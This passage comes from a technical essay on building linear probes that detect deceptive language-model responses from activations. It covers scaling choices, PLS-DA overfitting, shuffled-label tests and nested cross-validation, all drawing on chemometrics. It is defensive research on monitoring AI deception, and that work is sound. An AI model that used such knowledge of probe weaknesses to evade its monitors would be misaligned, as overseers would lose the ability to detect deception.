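SNV assumes that the information is in the shape of the curve. If scattered light turns a true spectrum $z$, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$, into $a+bz$, with $b$ positive, the mean becomes $a+bm$ and the standard deviation $bd$. SNV then gives $(a+bz_j-a-bm)/(bd)=(z_j-m)/d$, the same result as without scattering. Unit normalisation removes the factor $b$ but not the offset $a$.

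These methods can also create differences. Eardley-Brunt, Song and Vallance (2026), in *Optimising the choice of normalisation method for use in machine-learning classification*, describe two mass spectra with identical peaks A and B, one of which also has a much larger peak C. Dividing each spectrum by its total area shrinks A and B in the spectrum that contains C, so the two samples seem to differ in all three peaks.

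One argument for unit normalisation of activations is that Llama-family models divide the activation by its root-mean-square entry before each attention or feed-forward block. A block's input therefore depends on the activation's direction and hardly at all on its length.

### One dataset under eight treatments

The best-known demonstration that pretreatment matters comes from metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in cells. For *Centering, scaling, and transformations*, Van den Berg, Hoefsloot and colleagues (2006) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* on four carbon sources and used mass spectrometry to measure 140 metabolites in 13 samples. Concentrations in such data can differ 5,000-fold between metabolites, and the more abundant metabolites are not necessarily more important. For example, a cell contains far more of the energy carrier ATP than of a typical signalling molecule.

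They compared the five treatments above with three others: level scaling (dividing by the column mean), vast scaling (a version of autoscaling that favours stable columns) and a power transformation. After each treatment they ran a principal component analysis and ranked the metabolites by their contribution to the first three components.

The metabolite rankings changed greatly with the scaling method. Glyceraldehyde-3-phosphate, an intermediate in the breakdown of sugar, came 1st after range scaling, 11th after autoscaling, 38th after level scaling and 71st after centring alone. After centring alone, glucose-6-phosphate came first and a few metabolites dominated the components. Samples grown on the same carbon source formed clear clusters after range scaling, autoscaling, level scaling and the log transformation, but overlapped after vast scaling.

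Van den Berg and colleagues preferred autoscaling and range scaling. With these methods, a metabolite's rank no longer depended on its abundance, and many metabolites contributed, as one would expect given how interconnected a cell's reactions are. But the ranks were also less stable when the researchers left out some of the samples, and the dataset had no known correct answer to check them against. The researchers warn against "method mining", which means trying treatments until the result fits expectations, yet their own preference rests partly on what they expected to see. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that scaling matters than that autoscaling is right.

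In *Non-targeted UHPLC-MS metabolomic data processing methods*, Di Guida, Engel and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 46 serum samples into two classes. They then multiplied 96 randomly chosen variables in one class by known factors between 0.1 and 10, so they knew which variables an analysis should find. For finding these variables with PLS-DA, they recommend a generalised log transformation and no scaling. This differs from the earlier advice, though both groups wanted a method that ignores abundance. Log transformations suit multiplicative changes like the ones planted here.

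Scaling seems to matter less for classification. Eardley-Brunt and colleagues tried 420 combinations of treatments on mass spectra of blood plasma. The choice strongly affected how tightly the samples clustered but had much less effect on the performance of five classifiers. The best combination usually raised Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) by only 0.1 to 0.2 over no treatment, and for one clinical variable no treatment was best. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers picked the best of the 420 after seeing the scores.

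### Two examples that point in opposite directions

A difference-of-means probe might use two independent columns. In the first, the class means are 5 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 50. In the second, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1. The second column is far more informative because its means are one standard deviation apart, compared with a tenth of one in the first.

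If scores are normally distributed in both classes with the same standard deviation $\tau$, and the mean scores are $g$ apart, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This follows because the difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one has mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$.

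On raw data, the probe's weights are the gaps between the class means, 5 and 1. The mean scores are $5\times5+1\times1=26$ apart, and the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{(5\times50)^2+(1\times1)^2}\approx250$. Nearly all of this spread comes from the first column.

| Treatment | Gaps | Standard deviations | $g$ | $\tau$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 1 | 50 and 1 | 26 | 250 | 0.53 |
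| Pareto scaling | 0.71 and 1 | 7.1 and 1 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Autoscaling | 0.1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The scaling in the table uses the standard deviation within a class. Using the standard deviation of the whole column, as software normally does, gives the same AUROCs to two decimal places.

Autoscaling divides both the column and the gap by $s_j$, so the effective weight on the raw column is the gap divided by $s_j^2$. No other linear weights do better when the columns are independent and normally distributed, and each has the same variance in both classes.

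Now suppose an activation has 8,192 entries and only one is informative, with a standard deviation of 10 and a gap of 10 between the class means. The other 8,191 are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The team has 100 independent responses per class, so the two sample means of each noise entry differ by chance by about $0.1\times\sqrt{2/100}\approx0.014$. These differences become the noise entries' weights. On raw data they are negligible next to the informative entry's weight of 10, and the AUROC is 0.76.

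After autoscaling, the informative column has a weight of about 1 and each noise column has a weight of about 0.14. The squared noise weights add up to $8{,}191\times0.02\approx164$, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 12.8. The class means are still 1 apart, so the AUROC falls to about 0.52.

Autoscaling helps the probe when the columns with small standard deviations are informative and hurts it when they are mostly noise. The standard deviations alone are not enough to tell which case applies. Real activations lie somewhere between the two examples, and their columns are correlated, which neither example accounts for.

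### Which classifiers depend on scaling

Some classifiers produce the same scores whatever units the columns are in. Suppose that scaling replaces $x_j$ with $\tilde{x}_j=(x_j-\bar{x}_j)/s_j$. A weight $\tilde{w}_j$ on the scaled column has the same effect as a weight $\tilde{w}_j/s_j$ on the raw column, apart from a constant that the intercept absorbs. The same sets of scores can therefore be produced from either table. Unpenalised logistic regression finds the set with the lowest loss, so its scores are the same for both tables.

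Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has this property too. It corrects the difference of means for the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the columns within a class:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$$

If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the $s_j$, scaling turns the mean difference into $D^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$ and the covariance into $D^{-1}\Sigma D^{-1}$. The new LDA weights are $D\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$. Applied to the scaled activation $D^{-1}h$, their factor of $D$ cancels the $D^{-1}$, so the score is unchanged. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that for normal classes with a shared covariance, LDA has the highest possible AUROC, and logistic regression converges to the same direction as the amount of data grows.

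However, this invariance holds only when there are more independent rows than columns. With 200 rows and 8,192 columns, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and logistic regression needs either a penalty or early stopping. The effect of either depends on the units.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive the effect for linear regression with an L2 penalty. If the columns are uncorrelated and there is no noise, the penalty multiplies the true weight of column $j$ by

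$$\frac{n s_j^2}{n s_j^2+\lambda k_j^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $k_j$ is the number by which the analyst divided the column. Take the two columns with standard deviations of 50 and 1, and set $n=\lambda=200$. Without scaling, $k_j=1$, and the factors are 0.9996 and 0.5, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the narrow column. With autoscaling, $k_j=s_j$, and both factors are 0.5. The logistic loss has no formula this simple, but its L2 penalty favours wide columns for the same reason.

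A very heavy penalty makes the dependence on units stronger. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) points out that on balanced, centred data, logistic regression approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. The difference of means depends fully on the units, as the examples above show. PLS-DA does too, because it chooses its latent variables by their covariance with the labels, and multiplying a column by ten multiplies its covariance by ten.

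"Shrinkage LDA" refers to two methods that treat scaling differently. Both make $\Sigma$ invertible by shrinking it towards a simpler matrix. Alpman and Altun shrink it towards a multiple of the identity, so full shrinkage gives the difference of means on unscaled data. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, follow the scikit-learn library, which first standardises the columns within each class, so full shrinkage gives the difference of means after autoscaling.

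Unit normalisation and SNV can change the result of any of these classifiers, because they divide each row by a different number and no fixed set of column weights can undo that.

### Large coordinates and growing norms

Some activation entries in models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B are enormous compared with the rest, a disparity similar to the 5,000-fold differences in concentration. Researchers call these entries massive activations. According to *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), they first appear in the feed-forward block of the first layer, and most persist in the residual stream. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that they occur in fixed coordinates on the first token of the text. When the researchers gave small models a separate channel intended to make the massive activations unnecessary, they still came back.

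Averaging a probe over a whole conversation, including the first token, can make such a coordinate track the conversation's length. A value of 8,000 on the first token adds 80 to the average over 100 tokens but 40 to the average over 200. Averaging over the response alone avoids this problem.

Centring removes a massive coordinate that is the same for every sample, but one that varies can dominate a difference-of-means probe, as the wide column did above. Autoscaling prevents this but may amplify rounding error. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just below 8,000 are 32 apart, so a nearly constant coordinate of that size may vary only because of rounding.

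Activations also tend to grow in norm with depth, which complicates comparisons between layers. If one layer's activations are three times as large as another's, a probe needs weights only a third as large to produce the same scores, and the L2 penalty on those weights is a ninth as large. A fixed $\lambda$ on raw activations therefore penalises the probe on the layer with larger activations nine times more weakly, and that difference alone may make the layer look better or worse.

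Current deception probes deal with this in several ways. Natarajan and colleagues autoscaled their activations and found $\lambda=1$ best. Casademunt and colleagues also normalised theirs. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* divide all the entries at a layer by one number, the root-mean-square norm of 512 training activations. That puts the layers on a common scale but leaves the massive coordinates as dominant as before. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), which concerns probes that several models can share, uses only unit normalisation.

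### Measured effects on probes

None of these papers on deception probes compares autoscaling, Pareto scaling and no scaling, and no such comparison appears to have been published. Some measurements exist for related tasks.

Scaling activations to unit length seems to lose little useful information. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that probes for various concepts were almost as accurate on unit-length activations as on raw ones. Probes that used only the length were near chance, even in Gemma models, where lengths vary widely. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), normalising both the activations and the directions onto which the detector projects them improved the detection of harmful prompts. F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, rose from 84.5 to 86.3 on Llama-8B, by 2.3 points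 on Mistral-7B and by 1.8 points on OLMo2-7B. That detector compares projections across layers, so a common scale can help it more than it would help a probe on one layer.

Alpman and Altun report a similar gain for a method that joins all of a model's layers. When they transferred probes from one model to another, normalising each layer beforehand raised the median AUROC from 0.712 to 0.735.

The evidence on autoscaling is indirect. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to a model's answers and trained probes to tell whether the word was correct. Across three models, the difference of means had validation AUROCs of 0.52–0.65 after autoscaling, and 0.54–0.66 on raw activations at each model's best layer. The two ranges may come from different layers, but autoscaling evidently made little difference. LDA, which also corrects for correlations between columns, reached 0.61–0.77.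 But Bhandari and colleagues had at least 640,000 training examples, and a team with 200 could not estimate those correlations nearly as well.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a result close to the harmful case above. They trained probes to recognise false answers, using three models and three datasets. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty had a mean AUROC of 0.952. This fell to 0.790 when they first whitened the data, which means rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. They attribute the drop to amplified noise in the low-variance directions. Autoscaling equalises the variance of only the original columns, so it may well do less damage. Some correction for covariance was clearly useful, since shrinkage LDA scored 0.920 in the same experiments and the plain difference of means scored 0.834.

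The benefit can also depend on the model. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared shrinkage LDA with a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, using text embeddings. It reports that LDA did better in all 16 comparisons on E5-Mistral embeddings and worse in all 16 on BGE-large embeddings.

A correction that helps on the original data can hurt elsewhere. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, Alpman and Altun compared nearly full shrinkage with full shrinkage, which is the plain difference of means. Full shrinkage lowered the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 on the original model but raised it slightly, from 0.81 to 0.82, on other models. The low-variance directions that the covariance correction emphasises were evidently more useful on the original model than on the others.

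A linear probe may tolerate small mismatches in the scaling statistics. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one model and tested them on another. Switching between the two models' means and standard deviations changed the AUROC of linear probes by about one point at most, but the recall of a small neural network collapsed with the wrong statistics.

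### Choosing and reporting a scaling

For the invented dataset, a team can begin by calculating the length of each of the 200 activations at every layer and the standard deviation of every column. If activation length alone separates honest from deceptive responses, the responses probably differ in something simple, such as their number of tokens. If a few columns vary hundreds of times as much as the rest, an unscaled difference-of-means probe will mostly measure those columns.

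The team should then write down a short list of centring and scaling treatments before it sees any results. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, sensible candidates are autoscaling, centring followed by division by one number per layer, and unit normalisation followed by centring. The team should tune $\lambda$ separately for each treatment, because scaling changes how strongly a given $\lambda$ penalises the weights. It must compute means and standard deviations from the training responses alone. For a difference-of-means probe, which has no penalty to tune, the team should at least compare raw and autoscaled columns.

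If the candidate scalings perform about equally, as the plasma experiments suggest they often will, dividing by one number per layer is the cautious choice when columns with little spread look noisy, and autoscaling is better when a few massive coordinates dominate. If the team autoscales, it should drop columns that hardly vary, or add a small constant to every $s_j$, to avoid dividing by values near zero.

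The order of averaging and normalising also matters. For example, if a response has two tokens with activations $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their average is $(1.5,0.5)$, which points mostly along the first coordinate. Normalising each token to unit length first gives an average of $(0.5,0.5)$, in which the two coordinates are equal.

Once the probe is finished, the team can fold an autoscaling into its weights:

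$$w_j=\frac{\tilde{w}_j}{s_j} \qquad\qquad b=\tilde{b}-\sum_j\frac{\tilde{w}_j\,\bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

The detector then works directly on raw activations, and nobody can accidentally recompute the means on new data and shift the scores.

Di Guida and colleagues looked at 51 metabolomics papers from 2014 and found that several did not state their processing methods. A probe paper should state the layer, the tokens, the order of averaging and scaling, the formula, the data used to compute the means and standard deviations, and any dropped columns. It should also state the penalty and how the software defines it, and give the results for every scaling the team tried, including those it rejected.

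## How PLS-DA and linear probes overfit

A classifier overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. PLS-DA and linear probes both overfit easily when the data have more features than samples. Chemometricians have documented this problem in PLS-DA at length, and much of what they found should apply to probes, because PLS-DA is a linear probe with an unusual way of choosing its weights.

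### PLS-DA step by step

Let $X$ be the table of activations, with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. For two classes, PLS-DA works as follows.

1. Code each deceptive response as $+1$ and each honest one as $-1$ in a vector $y$, and centre the columns of $X$.
2. Compute the weight vector $w = X^{\top}y$ and divide it by its length. Each entry is proportional to the covariance of one column with the labels.
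3. Compute the scores $t = Xw$, one per response. These are the values of the first latent variable.
4. Deflate the table by subtracting from each column whatever $t$ can predict of it: replace $X$ with $X - tc^{\top}$, where $c = X^{\top}t/(t^{\top}t)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the deflated table for each further latent variable.
6. Regress $y$ on all the scores, which gives a predicted label $\hat{y}$ for each response.
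7. Call a response deceptive if $\hat{y}$ is above zero.

Step 2 uses $X^{\top}y$ because, of all weight vectors of the same length, it gives the scores with the largest squared covariance with the labels (Krämer and Sugiyama, 2010, *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*). Every latent variable is a weighted sum of the original columns, so the finished model reduces to one weight vector and a constant, like any other linear probe.

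With $n/2$ responses in each class, the first weight vector before normalisation is

$$X^{\top}y = \sum_{\text{deceptive}} x_i - \sum_{\text{honest}} x_i = \frac{n}{2}\,(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})$$

which is the difference-of-means direction. Unequal classes change the length of this vector but not its direction, provided the columns are centred. They do affect where the cut-off falls.

The second latent variable corrects the errors of the first. If $r$ is the part of $y$ that the first latent variable did not fit, the second weight vector is proportional to $X^{\top}r$, so it gives larger weights to columns that vary with those errors. In the example below, column 1 contains the label plus a nuisance of $+3$ or $-3$, and column 2 contains only the nuisance.

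| Response | Column 1 | Column 2 | First score | Second score | $\hat{y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Deceptive | −2 | −3 | −2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Honest | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Honest | −4 | −3 | −4 | −0.6 | −1 |

Column 2 has no covariance with the labels, so the first weight vector gives it zero weight, and the first score alone misclassifies two of the four responses. The second latent variable includes column 2. The final model subtracts column 2 from column 1 and classifies all four responses correctly.

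The correction in this example is real. But in a table with thousands of columns, some combination of columns will match the remaining errors by chance, and PLS-DA will use it in the same way.

### Why a perfect fit is uninformative

A linear probe fits its training labels exactly if its weights and constant solve

$$w^{\top}h_i + b = y_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n$$

These are $n$ equations in $p+1$ unknowns. If $n$ is at most $p+1$ and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), a solution exists for every choice of labels. The 200 responses in the invented dataset give 200 equations in 8,193 unknowns, so a hyperplane can separate the classes perfectly under any of the roughly $1.6\times10^{60}$ ways to label the responses as honest or deceptive. A probe could therefore reach perfect training accuracy even if the team had assigned the labels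 by tossing a coin.

For larger $n$, a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate:

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{p}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the theorem by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points extends to two separable labellings if some hyperplane that produces it also passes through the new point, because shifting that hyperplane slightly can put the new point on either side. Otherwise, it extends to only one. The proof uses hyperplanes through the origin, so the constant $b$ counts as one extra dimension.

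According to the formula, a straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points in a plane and 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot separate are those that put opposite corners in the same class. The crossed design of test logs and answers has this pattern, so a classifier that adds evidence from the log to evidence from the answer cannot separate the classes.

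The share is also the probability of getting at most $p$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin, so it falls sharply around $n = 2(p+1)$. At a width of 8,192, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of 8,193 responses, 99.9% of the labellings of 16,000, half of those of 16,386, and about one in a million of those of 17,000. On these grounds alone, a perfect fit would not be surprising until a team had more than 16,000 responses.

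Real activations may not be in general position, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable in that case. If the 200 responses lay exactly in a 30-dimensional subspace, almost no random labelling would be separable. But activations usually vary at least slightly in many more directions, and an unpenalised classifier can use a direction with tiny variance by giving it a huge weight.

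Perfect fits are common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could separate the training data at each of 28 layers for six datasets. It did so in 152 of 168 cases, though this count is approximate because some fits did not fully converge. The training data for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, were separable at 26 of the 28 layers, but carefully tuned probes at the best layer were only 74–79% accurate on test data across six models.

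### Experiments with meaningless labels

In 2008, metabolomics researchers showed how misleading PLS-DA's fit can be. They arbitrarily divided 23 healthy volunteers into groups of 11 and 12, then fitted a PLS-DA model to nuclear magnetic resonance spectra of their urine, each with 382 readings. A score plot, which shows each sample's values on the first latent variables, separated the two groups clearly. But in cross-validation, the model predicted group membership worse than a constant guess would have.

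They then used a real difference, sex, and shuffled the labels of the 11 men and 12 women 2,000 times. Guessing should misclassify 11.5 of the 23 people on average. With shuffled labels, PLS-DA misclassified only 1.5 when tested on the samples used to fit it. It misclassified 10.0 in ordinary cross-validation, where the same held-out samples also determined the number of latent variables, and 11.5 in nested cross-validation, which keeps the tested samples out of that choice. With the true labels, nested cross-validation gave 3.35 errors, so the spectra did contain information about sex, but the score plot would have looked convincing with true or shuffled labels.

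Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, gave random labels to random points and used sample-to-column ratios of 2:1, 1:2, 1:20 and 1:200. As the ratio fell, the two classes looked more separate on the plots, but the cross-validated error stayed near one half (0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48). The invented dataset's ratio, about 1:41, lies between the last two.

A score plot can also exaggerate a real but weak difference. Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, simulated samples with 360 variables, ten of which carried class information. A model built on 40 samples separated the classes perfectly on its score plot, but they overlapped heavily among 1,960 new samples.

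The plot looked even better with orthogonal PLS-DA, a variant that gathers the class information into a single latent variable, but the predictions were no more accurate. Bevilacqua and Bro also compared the two methods on blood samples from women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within five years. The groups were not clearly separated in the ordinary PLS-DA plot of the first two latent variables, but were almost perfectly separated in the orthogonal plot. That separation did not hold up in cross-validation or on test samples. Researchers still use orthogonal models for display. *Systems serology identifies FcR-related autoantibody signatures*, for example, orthogonalised its models to make the plots clearer, though it also cross-validated them.

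In 2018, another group measured how much ordinary cross-validation still overstates accuracy. They applied PLS-DA to pure noise, where the true accuracy is 50%. They chose the number of latent variables that gave the best cross-validated accuracy and recorded that accuracy as the result. The average reached 67% with independent variables and 70% when the correlation between variables was 0.9. With only 18 samples, a single run could exceed 90%.

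The optimism was greatest when the number of variables was one less than the number of training samples, and it declined as the number of variables grew beyond that. Raw activations usually have far more entries than this. But a team that keeps 160 entries of the activation for 160 training responses could be near the peak, if the result carries over from simulated noise to activations.

### The dispute over PLS-DA

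These failures have led some chemometricians to question the method itself. Brereton and Lloyd (2014) argue in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis: taking the magic away* that PLS-DA has no significant advantage over traditional classifiers and is "an algorithm full of dangers". With two classes of equal size, PLS-DA with one latent variable gives the same classifications as assigning each sample to the nearer class mean, and PLS-DA with all the latent variables gives the same classifications as linear discriminant analysis. On this view, PLS-DA just interpolates between two older and simpler methods. Gromski, Muhamadali and colleagues (2015) also conclude, in *A tutorial review*, that several good alternatives are readily available.

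Bevilacqua and Bro list among the advantages of PLS-DA its ability to handle missing readings, correlated variables and tables with more columns than rows. *Partial least squares for discrimination* (2003) makes a formal case for preferring it to principal component analysis for separating classes. Simulations by Ruiz-Perez and colleagues only partly support this. PLS-DA was much better than principal component analysis at finding the informative variables when the classes formed clusters, but worse when a linear inequality defined the classes. Brereton and Lloyd themselves value PLS-DA for exploration, because its weights can point to the metabolites or spectral peaks that distinguish two groups.

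Direct comparisons do not settle the dispute. Fordellone and colleagues trained on 111 olives and reported a test error of 0.8% for PLS-DA, against 15.7% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. But the test set had 51 olives, so one mistake would be a 2% error, and 0.8% cannot be a simple error rate. PLS-DA had an adjusted Rand index of 0.71, and two regularised forms of discriminant analysis had 0.70, which fits Brereton and Lloyd's view that established methods do about as well as PLS-DA.

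The case for PLS-DA is weaker for activations than for spectra because the entries of an activation have no physical meaning that the PLS-DA weights could reveal. A probe builder could still use PLS-DA as a compromise between the difference of means and linear discriminant analysis, but would have to show that it beats a well-tuned logistic regression.

### Why plots of activations mislead

Researchers often illustrate a probe by projecting activations onto its direction and drawing a histogram for each class. If the histograms show the training responses, they have the same defect as a score plot. Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be.

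Suppose a team shuffles the labels of 200 independent responses and computes the difference of means. Let the $p$ columns be independent noise with variance 1. The two class means still differ by chance in every column, so the squared length of $w$ is about $4p/n$. The mean scores of the two classes are $w^{\top}(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}) = \lVert w\rVert^2$ apart, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of about $\lVert w\rVert$. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is therefore

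$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert} = \lVert w\rVert \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

At a width of 8,192, the gap is 12.8 standard deviations. The histogram would show two narrow peaks far apart, even though the labels are meaningless. On new responses, the expected gap is zero.

Correlation between the columns reduces the effect because the noise then has fewer independent directions in which to differ. The formula still holds approximately if an effective dimension replaces $p$:

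$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

where $v_j$ is the variance along principal component $j$. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compute the same quantity, called the participation ratio, for vision models. It equals $p$ if all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. For 200 responses with shuffled labels, the difference of means would give roughly these results on its own training data:

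| Effective dimension | Gap in standard deviations | Training AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 12.8 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The true AUROC is 0.5 in every row. The lower rows may be closer to real activations, since a few dozen components hold much of the variance in some language models. Correlation helps unpenalised logistic regression less, which can still reach a training AUROC of 1 as long as the remaining directions have some variance.

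The separation comes from fitting the direction to the responses on the plot. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether random directions could separate test prompts from real conversations, and found AUROCs near 0.5 at every layer of six models. Probes fitted to shuffled labels also fail on new data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.488 for such probes, against 0.71–0.77 with real labels. However, one shuffled probe reached 0.622 at its best layer, so choosing a layer after seeing the results can make a meaningless probe look slightly useful.

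A team with the invented dataset should therefore fit the direction on, say, 40 scenarios and plot only the responses to the other 10. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* recommends separate plots for training, cross-validation and test data, which make overfitting visible. Before pooling held-out scores from several folds in one plot, the team should check that the scores are on a common scale, because each fold has its own direction and constant. Bevilacqua and Bro solve the equivalent problem for PLS-DA by rotating each fold's model to match a model fitted to the full data.

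### What a penalty or fewer latent variables change

On separable data, the weights of unpenalised logistic regression grow without limit. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) states the known result that, under gradient descent, their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. The few responses nearest the boundary determine this direction, so replacing a handful of them can change it considerably.

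An L2 penalty makes small-variance directions expensive to use, because they need large weights. Degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly a model's fitted values respond to changes in the labels, express the effect as a number. For linear regression with an L2 penalty, they are

$$1 + \sum_j \frac{v_j}{v_j+\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ in the same units as the variances. A direction with $v_j$ far above $\lambda$ counts as nearly one degree of freedom, and a direction far below it counts as almost none. Suppose that 200 responses vary along 199 components, 30 with variances of $100\lambda$ and 169 with variances of $0.01\lambda$. The model has about 32 degrees of freedom. If the same total variance were spread evenly over all 199 components, it would have about 188 and could follow shuffled labels much more closely.

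Using fewer latent variables restricts PLS-DA in a similar way, but the number of latent variables understates its flexibility because PLS-DA uses the labels both to build the latent variables and to regress on them. Krämer and Sugiyama estimated the degrees of freedom for three datasets and found that they always exceeded the number of latent variables plus one. The excess was larger when the columns were less correlated. They also proved that if the data are autoscaled and the largest principal component holds a share $g \leq 1/2$ of the variance, a model with one latent variable has at least $1+1/g$ degrees of freedom. For example, it has at least 11 when the share is 10%.

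If a team reports the same results it used to choose its settings, those results are biased even when the variables are correlated. In the 2018 noise experiments, correlated variables made the bias worse.

Tuning the penalty helps on real activations. Gao and colleagues compared a tuned penalty with a fixed, light one on six models and six datasets, and tuning raised mean test accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 percentage points. They also refitted the probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the non-test data. The median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without. However, too heavy a penalty suppresses any part of the deception signal that lies in low-variance directions.

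### The difference of means and confounds

The difference of means overfits less because it only averages. With 200 responses split evenly between two classes, each response contributes a hundredth of its class mean, however close it lies to the boundary, and the method does not adjust to correct individual errors. Gao and colleagues found that its directions were more stable on average across layers than those of tuned logistic regression. On one dataset, Common, its best-layer accuracy was also higher than that of lightly penalised logistic regression on all six models. But tuned logistic regression was 4.0 points more accurate on average over all the datasets, so the difference of means is more stable but misses some of the signal.

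Averaging removes chance differences between the classes but keeps consistent ones. Suppose the label shifts one column by $+1$ or $-1$, and a confound that always agrees with the label in training shifts another by $+2$ or $-2$. The difference of means weights the two columns in the ratio 1 to 2. The maximum-margin direction does too, under the assumptions of a theorem in *Peel, Don't Whack*. A deceptive training response scores $1\times1+2\times2=5$. If the confound points the other way in a new deceptive response, the score is $1\times1-2\times2=-3$, and the probe classifies it as honest. More training data of the same kind makes the estimate of this wrong direction more precise.

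As with the ovarian cancer spectra, held-out data from the same source cannot expose the problem. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% balanced accuracy in cross-validation. None of 5,000 shuffles of the labels matched that accuracy. But the tasks for each kind of reasoning had a different format, and this difference accounted for the entire result.

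## Splitting the data and choosing settings without leakage

A linear probe can fit any labels on 200 responses, so a team has to judge it on responses that weren't used to build it. Camacho counts two steps as model building. An algorithm fits some parameters, such as weights, and the analyst selects others, such as the number of latent variables. If the test responses influence either step, this is data leakage, and the measured performance is usually too high.

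Cross-validation divides the samples into folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. It can be used to select a model or to test it. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first separating the two uses clearly. One round of cross-validation can't do both, because the best setting's score is partly due to luck on those particular folds.

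### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation uses an inner loop to select settings and an outer loop to test the result. In the invented dataset, with four responses to each of 50 scenarios, it would work as follows.

1. Divide the scenarios at random into five outer folds of ten, keeping the four responses to each scenario together.
2. Set one outer fold aside, which leaves 40 scenarios.
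3. Divide these 40 into five inner folds of eight.
4. For each candidate combination of settings, train a probe on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Leave out each inner fold in turn and average the five scores.
5. Take the combination with the highest average and train a new probe with it on all 40 scenarios.
6. Score this probe on the ten scenarios from step 2.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other outer folds and average the five results.

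Every decision that depends on the data belongs in steps 3 to 5.

| Decision | In the invented dataset |
|---|---|
| Scaling parameters | The mean and standard deviation of each column |
| Scaling treatment | Autoscaling, division by one number per layer, or unit normalisation |
| Variable selection | Which of the 8,192 entries to keep, if the team drops any |
| Layer | One of 80 |
| Token position | The last token of the response, or an average over all its tokens |
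| Penalty or latent variables | Five values of $\lambda$ for logistic regression, or one to ten latent variables for PLS-DA |

Logistic regression on all the entries has 2,400 combinations of settings (80 layers, two token positions, three scalings and five penalties). Over the whole procedure, step 4 trains 25 probes for each combination, or 60,000 in total. Training each probe is a small calculation on stored activations, but the team could avoid most of the work by fixing the token position and scaling in advance.

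The means and standard deviations come from the 32 training scenarios in step 4 and from all 40 in step 5. Camacho exempts transformations that use only a sample's own values, such as SNV or unit normalisation, because a finished model can apply them to a new sample in the same way.

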